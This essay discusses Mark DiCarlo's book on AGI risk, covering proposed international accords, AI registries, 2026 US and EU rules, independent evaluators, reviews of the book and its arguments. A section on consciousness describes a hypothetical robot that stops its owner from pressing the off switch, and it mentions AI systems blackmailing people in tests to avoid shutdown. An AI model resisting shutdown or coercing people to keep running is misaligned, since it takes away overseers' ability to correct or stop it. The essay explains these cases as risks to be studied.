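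In the essay he writes that countries made the nuclear treaties because they recognized that survival depended on restraint, and that the treaties did not require trust. This is the best argument for trying to govern AGI. The treaties have been imperfect, as he concedes, but the world is better off with them.

### A patchwork instead?

One interviewer raised with DiCarlo the less ambitious prospect of a patchwork of national rules, an idea the interviewer attributed to the security expert Bruce Schneier. This avoids the Hobbesian difficulty, because each country already has courts and police. Countries can also try different rules and copy whatever works. But a developer can move its work to the country with the weakest rules, and a government that is itself in the race may prefer its own rules to be weak.

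Under the Convergence registry proposal, countries would start with national registries, then agree on common standards and accept one another's registrations, and perhaps eventually share a single registry.

DiCarlo says any such regime must balance autonomy against paternalism, that is, leaving people free to decide for themselves against restricting them for their own good. This framing is slightly odd, because stopping a laboratory from endangering the public protects other people and is no more paternalistic than stopping a drunk driver. A government acts paternalistically when it limits what adults may do with a chatbot at their own risk, for example because they might lose the habit of thinking.

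The stronger worry is that enforcing controls on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. The interviewer raises this objection in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Merion West's interview with the AI safety expert David Krueger. An international body able to shut down any developer anywhere would have even more authority, so DiCarlo's call for accountability and openness would have to apply to it as well as to developers.

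### The pause letter and the citizen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. DiCarlo signed it but did not expect anyone to pause, and his account of the race explains why. The letter had no registry and no penalty, so a company that obeyed it would have let the others go ahead. Signing still made sense as a way to get attention, which DiCarlo regards as his job.

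He asks something similar of citizens. Besides the reading, boycotts and talks with politicians that he recommended in Santa Barbara, he wants them to demonstrate if need be. The Humanist Perspectives essay directs Canadians to the website ConcernedAboutAI.com and to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. In the same essay DiCarlo dismisses media literacy as an answer to deepfakes (AI-generated images and voices), which is surprising for a teacher of critical thinking. He argues that making people more sceptical cannot keep pace with a technology whose users set out to deceive them, so on this view education is useful mostly as a way to bring about regulation.

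This route is indirect. A Canadian who persuades Solomon gains one vote for an accord that depends on the United States and China, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Boycotts put more direct pressure on the companies, provided enough paying customers join.

### The rules in 2026

The American rule that DiCarlo praised is no longer in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report on security and safety tests for the most capable models. As of September 2024, no model had reached the threshold, according to McKernon and colleagues. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

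Trump's own order followed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their skill at cyberattack and defence. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) saw the order as the basis of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory.

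Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it generally only in July, after the administration approved it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will take a government request seriously.

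So the United States now has a penalty large enough to worry a leading developer, as DiCarlo wanted, but without the openness he also wanted. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Semafor, whose columnist suspects that officials have not yet developed much of a method. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An international inspectorate would depend on whether such sharing is allowed. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because developers cannot avoid a penalty by following rules that nobody has told them. The framework also excludes models that anyone can download, as *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports, although no government can recall those models once they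 are released.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have each taken up their own legislation on frontier AI, and OpenAI has proposed turning those state measures into a federal law that would override the states. Germany decided in June to set up an AI security institute, though LawAI finds that its scope is unsettled and that its first task is mainly cybersecurity.

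Registries exist too, but for different purposes. China has had one since 2021, and providers of algorithms that can sway public opinion must file with it within ten days of publication. McKernon and colleagues think its main purpose is to manage public opinion, so a registry can be used for censorship as well as safety. The European Union's AI Act provides for a register of "high-risk" systems, such as those in policing or education, but it holds little more than contact details. Article 52 of the Act is closer to DiCarlo's idea. It requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, set at 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission can fine those who break the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

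The United Nations hosts plenty of discussion about AI governance but does not enforce any rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can inspect a laboratory. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, records the view of participants in its discussions that the principles almost every country endorses will remain aspirations until somebody turns them into practical tools.

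The companies themselves have provided the nearest thing to DiCarlo's inspectors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), keeping the right to redact confidential information and to request delays. These people can see a model long before its release, which the Convergence registry would not allow. However, they are there by invitation, and although they could publish an alarming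 finding, they could not make the company stop.

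## How was the book received, and are the criticisms fair?

Only two periodicals appear to have reviewed *Building a God*. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly ran an unsigned paragraph on 4 November 2024, more than two months before publication, according to the bookseller Past Forward, whose listing cites no other review. Carl Lee Tolbert's *Book Review* (2025) followed in The Journal of Values-Based Leadership. The journal's catalogue entry has no abstract, so it doesn't show whether Tolbert liked the book. Library, humanist, sceptic and philosophy periodicals seem not to have reviewed it, which is a little surprising because DiCarlo was once named Canada's Humanist of the Year.

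Interviewers took more interest. Mitch Joel's introduction on Six Pixels of Separation describes the book as "sobering yet practical", and Jim Euchner interviewed DiCarlo for the journal Research-Technology Management. Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, was less favourable, and his programme notes begin one sentence about DiCarlo with "Like so many other self-styled ethicists". The label is unkind, since the same notes list DiCarlo as Ethics Chair for the Canadian Mental Health Association. None of these introductions is a review, because hosts want people to listen to their interviews.

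Ordinary readers generally liked the book. On Goodreads, 21 of 29 ratings were four or five stars, and the average was just under four. Five people left comments. One thought nobody could write a better book on the subject. Another, who found it through an ambassador's recommendation in McKinsey's *What to read next*, had hoped for more technical detail. A self-described beginner found it informative and posted the same comment in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, which come from people who receive advance copies. The sample is small, and people who choose a book about the dangers of AI are probably more worried about them than most.

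*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, covers the same subject and has done far better. Introducing Soares on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman called it a "blockbuster" that everyone in the AI world was debating. DiCarlo's more moderate position is reasonable but harder to sell. Bernstein reports that he told his Santa Barbara audience he was glad Yudkowsky and Soares were making their case, even if things were not quite so dire.

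### The Publishers Weekly review

The Publishers Weekly reviewer calls the book a "scattered treatise" and says DiCarlo exaggerates when he claims that controlling AI matters more than combating climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. The reviewer also objects that he does not explain how a machine would become conscious.

Several of the complaints are about how DiCarlo wrote the book. The reviewer thinks DiCarlo gets lost in "granular tangents" and almost forgets AI during a chapter-length explanation of basic ethics and critical thinking, with sections on cultural relativism, religion and morality, and Thomas Hobbes. As an example of how elementary the explanation gets, the reviewer quotes his advice that an argument needs "at least one premise supporting a conclusion". The reviewer also complains that long block quotations on nearly every page make the book feel like a collection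 of other authors' thoughts.

The reviewer compliments only DiCarlo's criticism of proposals to program human values into AI. DiCarlo asks who decides which values count and what it means to act on them. The reviewer finds these criticisms sound but thinks DiCarlo has nothing better to offer, and concludes that the book does not stand out in a crowded field.

DiCarlo does not seem to have replied to the review. His interview with Jacobsen took place before it appeared, so the interview shows what he was trying to do but is not a rebuttal.

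### The chapter on reasoning

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that he included the material on reasoning and ethics so that people could "work through what's happening in AI" and decide whether it is a good thing. Given that aim, a chapter on how to argue belongs in the book. It is one of six chapters, and citizens who learn only about AI's dangers are poorly prepared to judge politicians' proposals for dealing with them.

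The topics on the reviewer's list are also more relevant to AI than the review suggests. Cultural relativism is the view that right and wrong depend on the culture a person lives in. If it is true, a company in California has no obvious right to choose the values of a machine that people in Lagos and Jakarta will also use. Otherwise, somebody has to show which values hold everywhere. The reviewer praises DiCarlo for raising this very problem of who decides which values count. Hobbes also helps explain why rival states might need an accord with penalties.

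However, a chapter can cover relevant topics and still wander. One of the Goodreads readers had stopped using AI entirely for fear of losing the ability to think critically, so was likely to welcome a lesson in critical thinking. Yet this reader took off a star because the theory seemed oddly placed and distracted from the argument about AI. The reader also kept adding points from later chapters to notes on earlier ones, and thought DiCarlo could have organised the book better.

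An admirer and a hostile reviewer both make this complaint, so it is probably justified. The fault is in how DiCarlo carried out the plan. He could have taught what a premise is by analyzing a claim about AI, such as that America must race to build AGI because China will.

DiCarlo's decision to leave the practical advice until the final chapter is odder given his own timetable. He expects AGI within years and knows from his work with Ontario's schools how slowly critical thinking spreads, so he might have put the advice first. Another Goodreads reader singled out the final chapter for things that "regular humans can do".

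The complaint about quotations fits DiCarlo's habits elsewhere. In Santa Barbara he quoted a *Jurassic Park* character and the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. With Jacobsen he drew on Arthur C. Clarke, Daniel Kahneman and Donald Rumsfeld. Newcomers may find it useful to learn how many others share his worries. But DiCarlo often repeats claims without testing them, as with the two very different figures he attributes to Sam Harris for the size of the winner's lead in the AGI race.

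### Consciousness and the off switch

DiCarlo doesn't explain how a machine could become conscious, but this is a minor fault because nobody has an agreed explanation. A more serious problem is that he sometimes talks as if the danger depended on consciousness. He told Jacobsen that either the machine "doesn't harm us by just acting according to its commands, or it develops consciousness". His own paperclip example contradicts this, because the paperclip maker kills people by following its commands.

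Resistance to the off switch doesn't depend on consciousness either. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking shows why with the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It bursts through a wall and runs over the cats, and when the owner reaches for the off button, it stops her. The guest explains that the robot has no will to live and is only comparing two options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of coffee is 0 if she presses the button and 0.9 if the robot blocks her hand. A program that always picks the action most likely to produce coffee will block her hand. To do that, it needs a goal, some information about what the button does, and enough strength to stop her.

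This suggests a more generous reading of DiCarlo. In his discussion with Jacobsen, he worried about a machine that was both conscious and "aware of itself and its situation". The coffee robot is aware of its situation in a limited sense, since it has to take into account that somebody can switch it off, but it could do that without feeling anything. If this is all DiCarlo means, he is right to worry, and engineers could supply the missing mechanism by giving a machine information about itself, but "consciousness" is a misleading word for it.

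By late 2025 DiCarlo was drawing the distinction himself. In the Humanist Perspectives essay, he mentions AI systems that resorted to blackmail in controlled tests when their existence was threatened, then writes that "these are not conscious entities."

The book already contained material for the same argument. It lists what a misaligned AGI might do, and the Goodreads reader who took off a star copied out that list. It begins with evading shutdown and overlaps with the list in Maclean's. An AGI would not need an inner life to do anything on the book's list. The reviewer therefore attacked the weakest version of DiCarlo's case and left out a better one, though DiCarlo's wording made the mistake easy to make.

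Consciousness also matters because people would have duties to an AI that could feel pain, whether or not it ever tried to escape. According to Bernstein, DiCarlo said in Santa Barbara that AIs might come to feel pain and need rights and protection.

### The missing alternative

The criticism that DiCarlo has no alternative to programming human values into AI is only partly fair. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence good values, developers can wait to build one, and the accord is meant to make that possible. The reviewer mentions his call for regulation but doesn't treat it as an answer to the problem. It is only part of an answer, because an accord can only delay superintelligence, and somebody must still decide what the machine should do if people eventually build it.

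DiCarlo suggests that the machine itself follow the golden rule, which faces the same two questions he asks about other people's proposals. He has a fair answer to "who decides?", since so many religions teach the rule. He has more trouble saying what it means to act on it.

Applying the golden rule to AI raises again the question of whose values count. A hospital's AI might have bad news for two patients, one who wants to know everything and one who would rather not hear it. A doctor who treats both as she would like to be treated will treat one of them wrongly. An AI without wishes of its own would have to use somebody else's, and the hospital would have to decide whose.

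DiCarlo also gives a reason to doubt that any such rule would hold. Bernstein reports him as saying that an AI would bypass the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics "in an instant". The first of those laws forbids a robot to injure a human being, and a machine that could bypass it could presumably bypass the golden rule too.

DiCarlo's specialised "angels" would need very few values, which is closer to what the reviewer wanted, but only as long as nobody combines the angels.

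The reviewer is right about the machine's values, and DiCarlo more or less agrees. When he and Jacobsen discussed alignment, he said "Nobody knows" and added that he and his colleagues "hope to get there eventually". It would be harsh to blame a philosopher for failing to solve a problem that the laboratories have not solved either. He can still usefully show that a popular solution is less simple than it sounds.

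### Does AI come first?

DiCarlo repeats the disputed ranking outside the book. He told Jacobsen there was "no more important thing to worry about right now", and in a talk in Santa Barbara he put AI ahead of nuclear weapons and climate change. A reader who commented on Bernstein's report of the talk accepted that AI posed serious dangers but thought threats to human survival belonged "more in the fear/anger-mongering category".

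DiCarlo's main argument is that AI could kill everyone. If existential risks take priority, AI outranks world hunger, which is a terrible and continuing harm but does not threaten to end the species. For the same reason, it probably outranks climate change. Nuclear war is harder to rank because humanity might never recover from it either, so to put AI above it, DiCarlo has to compare the odds of the two catastrophes.

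The low end of his range is a 5% chance of harm to humankind. If "harm" means extinction, then with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million. Anyone who accepts that figure has good reason to put AI first.

If only a tenth of the 5% is a risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths falls to 40 million, leaving aside milder harms. Someone who sees a 3% chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people would expect 60 million deaths, and could sensibly worry more about nuclear war. DiCarlo has not shown which comparison is right, because he doesn't say what he means by "harm".

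The humanist declaration DiCarlo quotes in Humanist Perspectives recognises a duty of care to future generations. Extinction is much worse if we count those generations as well as the people killed, which strengthens his case for ranking AI above hunger. The duty helps him less with nuclear war, which could also deprive future generations of their lives. Calling the ranking "hyperbolic" goes too far, but DiCarlo has not proved that the ranking is right.

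He also argues that AI could help with the rival problems. In Santa Barbara he said that if people get AI right, it can solve the climate crisis and world hunger, and can offer peace by drafting ideal agreements. This argument is less convincing. Wars often continue because neither side will accept the other's terms, so both sides could refuse to sign even an excellent treaty drafted by AI.

DiCarlo could have left the ranking out. He counted about 400 people raising the alarm about AI, far fewer than work on hunger and climate change, so one more person might well achieve more by joining the smaller group, even if hunger is the more important problem.
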